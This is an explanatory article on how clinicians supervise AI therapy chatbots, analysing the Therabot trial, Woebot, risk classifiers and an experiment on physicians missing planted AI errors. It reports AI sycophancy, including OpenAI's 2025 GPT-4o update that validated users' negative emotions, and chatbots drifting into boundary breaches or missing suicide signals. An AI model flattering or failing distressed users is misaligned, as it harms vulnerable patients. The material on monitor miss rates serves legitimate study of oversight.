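# Clinician oversight of AI-driven psychotherapy: what supervision can and cannot catch

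## AI-driven therapy and the ways a clinician can supervise it

In AI-driven psychotherapy, software conducts part or all of the structured conversation that psychotherapy uses to treat mental distress. The patient types or speaks, and the program answers, usually with techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients test distressing beliefs against the evidence and practise new behaviour. Some tools are used between appointments with a human therapist, and others are used without one. The idea dates to 1966, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, but it became practical on a large scale only with language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

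In response to news reports of suicides and psychotic episodes among chatbot users, developers, professional bodies and legislators often propose keeping a clinician involved. In *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy*, Miner, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already described four possible arrangements, which were therapy by humans alone, human therapy with an AI listening in, AI therapy under human supervision, and therapy by AI alone. They expected supervised AI to widen access to care, but only as far as the supervisors' time allowed. In practice, "supervision" covers very different tasks, from approving every sentence to reading a few transcripts a month later, and what each can prevent depends on how the software works.

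### How a therapy chatbot produces a reply

People wrote every possible reply for older chatbots in advance, so a clinician could check a chatbot by reading its script. *More than a chatbot*, a 2025 paper on digital treatment programs, describes two generations of these systems. In the first, users picked options from a menu. In the second, they could type freely, and the software matched their words to patterns and returned a stored answer. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model instead composes a new reply each time from learned probabilities, so nobody can read all its answers before release.

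The model retains nothing from one message to the next. Each time the patient writes, the surrounding software assembles a text for the model to continue. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail for overit, a chatbot that helps people rethink a breakup in a single session of about 20 minutes. At every turn, the software combines standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's answers to a distress questionnaire, the timing of the breakup, the former partner's first name, the conversation so far, and directions for the current phase of the session. In the second phase, the directions require the model to find at least one limiting belief before moving on. The software also uses a second call to the same model to check the last three exchanges and record which milestones have been reached, such as whether the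 chatbot has challenged that belief.

The design splits the work to counter sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should question their views. Training on human ratings encourages this, and a model instructed to both comfort and challenge users tends to default to comforting them. The design seems to help somewhat. A week later, distress scores had fallen by 9.2 points among users who completed the follow-up, compared with 3.7 points in a control group that only filled in questionnaires, though about a third of the 254 participants had dropped out by then.

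Tools used for more than one session usually add a memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) breaks this into three steps: software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and inserts them into the new bundle. Many tools also put filters around the model. Olisaeloka and colleagues single out Woebot, a CBT chatbot, for its safety engineering. In its generative version, one program screens the user's message, another looks for an answer in a library of vetted material, and others check the finished reply for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm language before the user sees it.

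A risk classifier is a separate program that sorts messages by danger. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the company that makes the mental health chatbot Ash, describes one with two stages. A fast model flags any user message that might indicate risk, and a slower language model then confirms or dismisses each flag. If a suicide risk is confirmed, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. One user had developed a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier did not flag the code when it appeared alone. The chatbot, which had the user's explanation in its conversation history, recognised the code and gave crisis resources. Ash's classifier also has no access to the chatbot's replies, so a harmful reply to a calm message would not trigger it.

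### How the tool changes while people use it

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to the patient's input, its memory, sensor readings or software updates. A clinician may therefore be responsible for a system that behaves rather differently from when they tested it three months earlier, or even earlier the same evening.

A text chatbot's behavior changes fastest within a single conversation, because every message becomes part of the input for the next reply. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards should have stopped. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, all now old, in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 simulated patients. The first breach of a professional boundary, most often a promise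 that everything would certainly be fine, came after about nine turns on average, and after fewer than five when the simulated patient exploited weaknesses in the model's previous reply. Reading only the opening of a transcript is therefore a poor way to check it.

A chatbot's memory of earlier sessions can change how it replies in later ones. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students and then had several models give personal advice with and without that context. A stored profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1, so memory need not make a model sycophantic. Memory can also improve safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes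 short notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the danger emerged only over several conversations. When a chatbot uses memory, the transcript of one session is not enough to explain its replies, and a reviewer also needs to know what the memory added.

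Updates to the underlying model can also change what patients read. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and within days it was validating users' doubts and reinforcing their negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, without announcing the change in advance, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. A developer can partly guard against this by using a fixed version of the model, as Menzel and colleagues did with a dated release of Claude, but the developer's own edits to instructions, memory or filters can still change what patients read.

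Immersive therapy, delivered in virtual or augmented reality, adapts the fastest. ExpandXR, one of the systems Olisaeloka and colleagues cover, treats first responders with post-traumatic stress disorder using AI-driven characters that appear in the room through a headset. It tracks the patient's bodily reactions and adjusts the difficulty in real time. Nobody could approve each adjustment beforehand, so the therapist watches and can turn down the intensity or end the scene.

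### Five forms of supervision

The forms differ in what reaches the clinician and in how much is still open when it does.

| Form | What the clinician sees | When | What the clinician can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | Every draft reply | Before the patient does | The reply itself |
| Live watching | The session as it unfolds | Within seconds | The next reply, or whether the session goes on |
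| Review after sending | Every message, already delivered | Minutes to days later | The aftermath, through a correction or a call |
| Alarms with human follow-up | Whatever the software flags | After the alarm | The response to that one patient |
| Sampled audit | A selection of past conversations | Days to months later | Instructions, filters and thresholds for later patients |

In its strict sense, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person reviews the AI's output before it is sent. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a person reviewing the output and deciding whether and how to use it, and gives the example of a clinician checking drafted answers to patients' messages. An hour's delay does little harm to a routine message, but in a therapy chat at two in the morning it removes most of the reason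 for having the tool. A reviewer's approval also proves little by itself, since a draft sent unedited may have been good or the reviewer may have been tired. The paper cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and human abstractors.

A clinician can watch the conversation live without slowing it down, but has to keep up with it. Trained counsellors did this throughout the experimental sessions of VCounselor, a Chinese counselling chatbot. Live watching requires close to one professional per patient, which the software was meant to avoid.

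When clinicians review an AI's messages after it sends them, the delay matters most. Staff in the trial of the chatbot Therabot reviewed every message, which Olisaeloka and colleagues rate as the most rigorous human oversight they found. But reviewing every message does not help a patient who has already acted on bad advice. A good test, from Poursoltan and colleagues, is whether people detect errors while there is still time to correct them.

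Alarms let a clinician read only a fraction of the conversations. Human moderators reviewed flagged content for Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot for depression and anxiety, and for Clare, whose filter is designed to flag too much. An alarm's miss rate is the share of real problems it fails to catch, and its positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that point to a real problem. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing the software's assessments, and the clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in six. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's conversations against a rubric, had flagged the same six plus five harmless ones. That gives a miss rate of zero and a positive predictive value of 6/11, or 55%. With only six cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 46%.

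Someone also has to choose how sensitive the alarm is, and in the study by Stamatis and colleagues, the clinicians' available time determined that choice. The team ran their judge four times on each conversation. For a batch of 10,000 from September 2025, a single flag sent a conversation to clinicians unless the safety classifier had already caught it. The clinicians read 276 conversations and found nothing in 231 of them. This was more reading than they could sustain, so the team raised the threshold to three flags out of four for the December batch. The clinicians then read 68 conversations, of which 35 were true positives. The higher threshold probably did little harm here, because in none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags had the user needed crisis resources and not received them.

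That exercise was a sampled audit, and it shows the limits of auditing. Among 20,000 conversations, the clinicians confirmed three about self-harm in which the chatbot had offered no crisis resources. Because the transcripts were anonymous, the reviewers could not have contacted those users, and the audit could only help improve the system for later ones.

Alarms and audits make up most of what engineers call human-on-the-loop oversight, in which the AI acts on its own while people watch flags, samples and overall measures, and can step in. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, defend this arrangement for the coaching tool of the American company Grow Therapy and carefully distinguish it from human-in-the-loop. Many others do not keep the two terms separate. Lyra Health's *What AI With "Human-in-the-Loop" Means at Lyra* (2026) applies the phrase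 to clinicians who help design and test the software, to providers who review clients' AI interactions with the help of automatic summaries, and to a round-the-clock team that takes over when a model detects a crisis. These are real safeguards, and some may well protect clients better than a bored reviewer would, but none involves a person approving a reply before the client reads it.

Researchers, like companies, use "human in the loop" loosely. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, a 2024 proposal, applies the term to a whole stage of development and compares that stage to a car with adaptive cruise control, which is human-on-the-loop by the strict definitions. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a 2026 review of chatbots for cancer patients, found some human oversight described in 15 of its 24 reports.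 It cautions that this does not amount to 15 clinically monitored systems, since "oversight" included developing the tool and validating its content. The same ambiguity complicates the debate over whether supervision is necessary. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman holds that a human must always be in the loop, while the law professor Hank Greely says it depends on the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind Therabot, also says yes for now, but adds that "the nature of that loop can vary", so people who agree that a human is needed could still supervise the AI in very different ways.

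### What the clinician needs in order to help

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a supervisor must have to prevent harm: the power to affect the system or its consequences, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including their attention), and the right intentions. In therapy, clinicians' intentions are seldom the problem, but knowledge and power each tend to fail in two ways. The clinician must see the problem and recognise it as one, and must also be in time and have the power to act.

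Recognition is the condition people most easily take for granted. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking, either by accepting its output or by missing what it fails to flag. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay vigilant for more than half an hour. Better software makes this worse because errors become rarer and watching for them becomes duller. Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many have proved unimportant. A batch in which 231 of 276 referrals contain nothing of concern is likely to cause it.

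In a hypothetical case, a woman in treatment for panic attacks tells her chatbot that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner and immediately felt calm. The chatbot congratulates her on respecting her limits and suggests that she skip Friday's office party too. The reply is kind and contains no forbidden words, but it is bad treatment. Avoidance brings short-term relief while maintaining the fear, and her therapist has spent a month encouraging her to return to crowded rooms.

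A clinician approving drafts would see this reply in time to rewrite it, but she would have to know about the month's work and notice the problem on what may be her two-hundredth draft of the evening. Someone watching live would have only a few seconds to notice it. A reviewer who reads the transcript on Wednesday morning has until Friday, which is enough time if he can reach the patient or her therapist. An alarm built for suicide risk would not go off, so a clinician who depends on it would never see the exchange. An audit that reads one conversation in fifty has a 2% chance of including this one, probably long after the party. The auditor could still rewrite the instructions so that the chatbot stops praising avoidance, which might help hundreds of other patients but would be too late for this one.

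If she had written that she wanted to die, the ranking would change, because an alarm could reach an on-call clinician at eleven, nine or ten hours before the careful reader saw her message on Wednesday.

### How common supervision is

Few published studies of AI-driven therapy describe human oversight while people are using the tool. Olisaeloka and colleagues screened 1,899 records and found 21 studies, from eleven countries, of purpose-built mental health chatbots that generate their own replies. Developers had focused on the model, with twelve studies reporting further training on selected data and nine reporting safety instructions in the prompt. Clinicians monitored conversations in Limbic Care, which supplements group CBT in Britain's National Health Service, and the arrangements for Therabot, VCounselor, ExpandXR, Emohaa and Clare also allowed people to notice problems. For ComPeer,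 a stress chatbot for students, researchers only stayed in touch with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring during delivery.

Some of this is less alarming than it sounds, because several of the 21 were prototypes. HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot, was tested only on simulated users, so there were no patients to supervise, though it did fail to recognise the simulated users' suicidal messages. The review also under-represents commercial products, which may have unpublished safeguards. However, five of the studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so even the supervised tools had often not been tested with the patients for whom supervision matters most.

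The studies report even less about adverse events, the harms that occur during a treatment. Only two of the 21 studies, those of Woebot and Therabot, reported a formal process for tracking them. The Woebot team logged no serious harm and four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover. No study defined what would count as an adverse event for a chatbot. A miss rate can't be calculated without a count of the real problems, and nobody has made that count for most of these tools.

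## The Therabot trial, in which staff reviewed every message

Therabot is a text chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began developing it at Dartmouth College in 2019. In March 2025 they and their colleagues published a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, the first trial of a generative chatbot for people with clinical levels of these symptoms. Staff read every reply the chatbot sent, so the trial comes about as close as any to testing what human reviewers can do with few limits on their time.

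The team needed three attempts to build a usable chatbot, Jacobson said in a podcast interview, Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025). They trained the first model on online peer-support forums, and it answered a message about depression by saying it wanted its own life to be over. They trained the second on psychotherapy training videos. It replied "mm hmm" and within a few turns was blaming the user's parents, and clinicians were happy with about one reply in ten. For the third, staff wrote the training conversations themselves from treatment manuals, playing both patient and therapist, and a colleague checked each conversation. Six months before ChatGPT appeared, staff rated about 90% of the replies as what they wanted. They then spent two years trying to provoke harmful answers, such as weight-loss tips for someone with an eating disorder, and wrote new training data wherever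 they succeeded.

### Who took part and how they fared

The researchers recruited 210 American adults through online advertisements and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Many had more than one condition. At the start, 142 had major depression, 116 had generalised anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

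The trial left out some of the people most likely to have an emergency. According to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, it excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality and anyone with bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues list severe depression as another exclusion. Some participants still expressed suicidal thoughts during the trial, so the screening lowered the risk but did not remove it.

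Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary of the paper, gives the changes on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list, and after eight weeks by 7.93 and 4.22. In the trial, a fall of five points counted as clinically meaningful. For anxiety and weight concerns, the groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which researchers usually call a large effect. At eight weeks the difference was 0.79 for anxiety but had shrunk to 0.63 for weight concerns.

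Most headlines took their figures from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, which reported average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures cover only the Therabot group. On the PHQ-9, people on the waiting list improved more than half as much over the same eight weeks without the chatbot. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and about 27% were already receiving other treatment. In a letter published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, a group of therapists, criticized the study's methods and accused its authors of bias. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but it is a normal choice for a first trial, and the differences between the groups are too large to dismiss.

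### What the reviewers saw and did

Staff could learn of a problem in two ways. The first was a classifier that looked for signs of a crisis. When it detected one, according to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, a flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency services, a suicide hotline or a text line, and a member of the care team called or texted the user to assess the risk. Meanwhile, Therabot kept talking, even if the user ignored the button and refused the call, because Jacobson thought that cutting off someone in distress could do serious harm. The classifier sometimes flagged people who talked about death but had no intention of harming themselves.

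The second way was to read each message after Therabot had sent it. Because the review came after sending, it does not meet the strict definition of human-in-the-loop, although Olisaeloka and colleagues call it that. The Mental Elf describes the readers as trained personnel, and Olisaeloka and colleagues call them clinicians. Hepburn says they were trained clinicians and researchers, which fits best with Jacobson's own account.

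For the first half of the trial, Jacobson read everything the users and the chatbot wrote, alongside other members of the team. He told Pushkin that he usually got to a message within about an hour and that he did not sleep much. He gave no response time for the second half. An hour is fast, and quite possibly as fast as a small academic group can manage when patients write in the middle of the night. But Heinz told Dartmouth that the study team had to be able to intervene "possibly right away" if a patient was suicidal or the software misbehaved.

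The readers and the classifier together led staff to intervene 28 times, 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

Jacobson judged that Therabot had responded appropriately in the crisis cases, but staff still contacted the users to make sure they had further support. The interventions therefore mainly added human support rather than correcting Therabot's mistakes. The published count does not show how many of the 15 interventions began with a classifier alert and how many began with a staff member reading the messages. If the classifier flagged all 15, staff who read only its alerts would have intervened in the same cases.

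The corrections are better evidence for reviewing every message. A number of participants described medical symptoms, including those of sexually transmitted infections, and asked how to treat them. Therabot answered, but the team would have wanted it to refer them to a doctor. Jacobson considered all of the advice fairly reasonable, but staff contacted everyone involved and recommended that they see a physician. The team had spent two years looking for failures, but nobody had anticipated this one. A classifier trained on crisis language is not designed to flag a question about a rash, and developers cannot write an alarm for a failure they have not thought of. People reading without a checklist could notice it. This suggests that complete review is most useful early in a tool's life, before its developers know what to screen for.

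### Why the counts give no miss rate

The trial can't show what share of problems the reviewers missed, because nobody read the transcripts a second time without knowing what the first readers had flagged. Catching 28 problems and missing three would be a miss rate of about 10%, while missing another 28 would make it 50%. Staff reviewed the messages of every participant with access to Therabot, so there is also no unreviewed group to show what would have happened in the 28 cases if staff had not intervened. Users could report errors too, which may have prompted some of the 13 corrections.

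The reviewers may well have let many flawed replies pass. The team had rated a little over 90% of an earlier version's replies as consistent with best practice. If two more years of work had raised that to 99%, and each of the roughly 26,000 messages users sent during the trial got one reply, about 260 replies would still have fallen short, or twenty for every correction that staff made. Either Therabot had become far better than 99%, or the reviewers contacted participants only about mistakes that seemed to justify a phone call. The second seems likelier, and it would have been a sensible policy, since participants would probably not want a call about every slightly clumsy answer. But it would mean that the 13 corrections include only the mistakes staff decided to act on. If a reply gently praised a patient for avoiding a party, a reviewer might have thought it merely imperfect, or seen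 no problem, and the mistake would not appear in the published figures.

Later papers differ on whether the Therabot trial had any adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues treat the 13 episodes as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a 2026 paper about a different chatbot, describes the trial as having had none.

### What it costs to read everything

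Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that 95% of the participants with access, about 101 people, used the chatbot and sent an average of 260 messages each on 24 different days. The center calls this a four-week period, but the most active user chatted on 60 days, so the figures must include the follow-up phase. The intervention counts probably do too. If so, users sent roughly 26,000 messages over about eight weeks, and staff intervened once for every 940 messages.

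The trial team has not said how many hours the reviewing took. The table gives an estimate for the trial and, in a second column, for a service of 100,000 users who write as much as the trial's participants did.

| Quantity | Trial | 100,000 users | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 101 | 100,000 | 95% of 106; the larger number is hypothetical |
| Messages from users | 26,260 | 26 million | 260 per user in the trial; assumes the same at scale |
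| Words to read | 2.2 million | 2.2 billion | Assumes one reply per message, with 25 words from the user and 60 from the chatbot |
| Reading time | 155 hours | 153,000 hours | Assumes 240 words a minute and a single reading |
| Full-time readers needed for eight weeks | Less than one | 640 | Assumes 30 hours of reading per person per week |
| Staff interventions | 28 | 27,700 | Trial count; assumes the same rate per user |

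The weakest assumptions are the message lengths, and doubling them would double the hours. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to think, look up what a patient wrote last week, write a note or make a call. If judging an exchange takes as long as reading it, the trial needed 310 hours and the larger service needs almost 1,300 people.

In a small trial, having staff available at all hours is harder than reading the messages. If all the participants had been active at once, they would have produced about 20 exchanges an hour, which take seven minutes to read. But someone had to be awake to read them. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least four full-time people, however little they have to do, and Jacobson lost sleep trying to do it with fewer. With 100,000 users, the night shift is easy to fill, and the volume of text becomes the difficulty.

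Reading a conversation takes much less time than conducting one. The average participant spent 6.18 hours with Therabot, which Jacobson compares to about eight therapy sessions, and a reviewer could have read it all in an hour and a half. One professional could therefore supervise about four patients in the time needed to treat one. That would be a substantial gain for most clinics but a tiny one compared with the shortage Therabot is supposed to relieve. According to Dartmouth, the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. At that ratio, 100,000 patients share 63 providers, a tenth of the number needed to read all their conversations.

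MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) cites a higher estimate of the workforce, one mental health clinician for every 340 Americans. About one person in three has a mental disorder in a given year, according to an interview summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, so 100,000 patients would correspond to a population of 300,000, with about 880 clinicians. Reading the messages would still occupy nearly three-quarters of them. A company could hire less qualified readers, who would be easier to find but perhaps worse at recognising subtle mistakes.

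The work would also be dull. At the assumed speed, a reader would go through about eleven half-hour sittings between interventions, and experiments on attention suggest that people are unlikely to stay alert for that long.

The trial's authors expect patients to receive a different form of supervision from the one they tested. Jacobson has never proposed having staff review every message in a public service. "One of the things that doesn't scale well is humans", he told MPR News. On the podcast he said that a deployed Therabot would have less oversight than the trial but always some, with software flagging the messages that people should see. Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that anyone could review every interaction outside a study.

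### How other closely supervised tools compare

Watching the Therabot conversations live, with one watcher per patient, would have taken about 620 hours, four times as long as reading them afterwards. But a counsellor watching live can interrupt after one bad reply, before a second follows. Counsellors supervised the chatbot VCounselor this way. It ran on a small language model that its developers had trained on only 80 annotated cases and connected to a store of diagnostic knowledge, so live supervision was probably wise.

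Limbic Care's patients are already in group therapy with a clinician. The chatbot runs on GPT-4 inside what its makers call the "limbic layer", a set of models that interpret the user's messages, detect emotional states and support decisions about safety. Before patients used it, clinicians rated the chatbot higher with the layer than without it, both overall and on therapeutic alliance, the sense of trust and shared purpose between patient and therapist. The clinicians who monitored its conversations also saw the patients in the group, whereas Therabot's reviewers had no such meetings and had to telephone. If a patient gets a strange idea from Limbic Care, the therapist may hear about it at the next meeting even if nobody noticed the message.

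*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026), a smaller pilot that combined the same elements, gave students a CBT chatbot alongside group sessions. Therapists could follow the exchanges, the software was designed to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse, and staff checked in with participants periodically. The software raised no alerts about harmful content during the study. The paper treats this as a sign of safety, and it may be one, but there would also have been no alerts if the software had missed harmful content. Someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged conversations to find out.

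*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial by Woebot's developers that relied on filters during use and on people afterwards. They randomly assigned 81 adults to a version of Woebot with generative replies and 79 to a version with scripted ones. They excluded people who had a plan or intent to kill themselves or who had attempted suicide in the past year. One classifier withheld worrying messages from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines, and another steered people back when they went off topic. The model's standing instructions forbade diagnosis, medical advice and offensive language. The team monitored participants for adverse events during the trial, but no one approved or corrected individual replies.

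After the trial, two staff members read each of the 2,207 replies the model had generated and marked it as a pass or a fail, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. They found no failures. The four undesired replies broke no rule. One was the message about a hangover, and the other three were answers in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish.

Woebot's result is more informative than Therabot's count in one respect, because two people read every reply and could report what the filters had let through. But the readers worked for the company, and they checked the replies against four narrow rules. Advice to skip a party would have passed if the reader did not class it as medical, as happened with the hangover message. The sample of 2,207 replies is also small. Staff corrected about one Therabot reply in 2,000, and a chatbot with that error rate would produce 2,207 replies without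 an error about a third of the time. So the clean result does not show that Woebot's filters did better than Therabot's training, or that they made reviewers unnecessary. Woebot also restricted its model much more, with about 27 generated replies per user and a handful of structured exercises, and developers can do more of the supervision in advance when a chatbot's task is narrower.

### Would it have worked without the reviewers?

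Participants received a chatbot together with a team of people who read their messages and sometimes called them. The trial shows only that this combination beats a waiting list. The researchers clearly told participants before they joined that staff would read their messages, which may have made some write less freely and others feel looked after. Neither effect would carry over to an app whose messages nobody reads.

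Staff intervened only 28 times in 26,000 messages, which can hardly explain the average improvement. About half of the 142 depressed participants, or 71, would have been in the Therabot group. If all 15 safety contacts had gone to different people in that group, and each had lowered the person's PHQ-9 score by a generous five points, they would still account for only about one point of the 3.5-point difference between the groups at four weeks. Most of the benefit must have come from something else, most likely the chatbot. Without staff review, Therabot would probably have reduced symptoms almost as much on average.

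The same argument fails for safety, because averages reveal little about rare events. Staff intervened 28 times, which is rare per message but more than once for every four users, although some users may have needed several interventions. In a service of 100,000 similar people, staff would make about 500 interventions a day, about 265 of them over safety concerns. Nobody knows what would happen to those people if staff didn't call. Many would be fine, since by Jacobson's account Therabot handled the crises well and the hotline button worked without staff. Even if the trial had no serious harm at all, with only 101 users the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 people in the larger service.

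A developer of an unsupervised product can therefore reasonably cite the trial for claims about symptoms, provided that the product is Therabot, but the trial offers very little support for claims about safety. Jacobson stressed in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that the results apply only to the system his team built. Heinz said when the trial came out that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

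Collecting the missing evidence would not take very much work. One person could reread all the transcripts, blind to the first readers' decisions, in about five working weeks on the assumptions above, or perhaps ten with time to think. This would give a first estimate of the miss rate. A new trial could also test the arrangement Jacobson has in mind by assigning some users to full review and others to alarms alone.

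### What the Dartmouth team has done since

In April 2025 Jacobson planned to test Therabot against human therapists and to seek clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. He already thought Therabot was probably not inferior to human therapists. That November he testified before the FDA's digital health advisory committee. By July 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot was in beta testing, and several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz were still telling legislators and regulators that AI therapy needs clinician oversight.

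On the podcast in 2025, the interviewer remarked that Jacobson had no money at stake, and Jacobson said he was considering both nonprofit and commercial routes. He and Heinz have since founded a company, Therabot Labs. Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credits Jacobson with working to license the technology from the college and to secure funding for the firm. The company is a good reason to involve outsiders in the next trial, particularly in deciding what counts as a reply that needed correcting, though it does not discredit the trial they had already published.

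Heinz has become less hopeful about FDA approval. He told Valley News (2026) in August that he did not expect Therabot ever to receive it, because the agency is used to judging products that stay fixed and Therabot keeps changing. He could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market, and for now people can use it only in approved studies. The newspaper also reports that the team trained its own model from scratch, whereas Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the version in the trial as a fine-tuned combination of two existing models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B. Heinz may have been speaking loosely, but if the model is new, the 28 interventions involved its predecessor, and reviewers in the current trials will see different mistakes.

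## Experiments on whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes

Nobody can calculate a miss rate for Therabot's reviewers, but experimenters can measure a miss rate in their own studies by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers miss. Joshua Biro and colleagues did this in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Their reviewers were physicians, not therapists, but they reviewed messages before they were sent, which is the strictest form of supervision. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with therapy messages.

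### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's online portal. Each message came with an AI-written draft reply, which the physician could edit before sending it to a fictitious patient. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the significant errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

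PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 physicians reviewing four AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error. Only five addressed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. The sample is small, so 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 41% to 85%, but even 41% would be poor for a safety check.

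Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but still sent the error. A clinic that counted edits as proof of careful reading would therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers caught.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Their confidence is understandable, since only four of the 18 drafts had serious problems and nobody told the physicians which ones.

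All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the same problems without AI. A tired doctor with a full inbox might mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug unaided. It is less likely that 13 of the 20 would have misspelt the same drug without the draft.

### How far the result carries over to therapy

A physician could have checked each of the four errors against a guideline or a reference book. Few mistakes in therapy can be checked this way. A reply can be accurate and kind but come at the wrong moment, or reinforce a fear that the treatment is meant to reduce. Suppose a man who has written about suicide for weeks tells his chatbot that he finally feels peaceful and has given away his guitar. A draft congratulating him would contain no false statement, but it would treat an alarming message as an ordinary one. Of the four planted errors, the ketoacidosis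 draft is the most similar to this, and 15 of the 20 physicians let it through.

Often the AI's mistake is failing to ask a question, and a reviewer has to think of that question to catch the mistake. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to portal messages. Three small language models, writing without special guidance, expressed empathy in 94% of their drafts, compared with 85% of the clinicians' replies. But they asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example from the same project. A 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous, and the AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet. The physician deleted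 this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

Therapists also can't count on recognizing advice written by an AI. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell the AI's advice from the experts', and they rated the AI's higher for emotional and motivational empathy.

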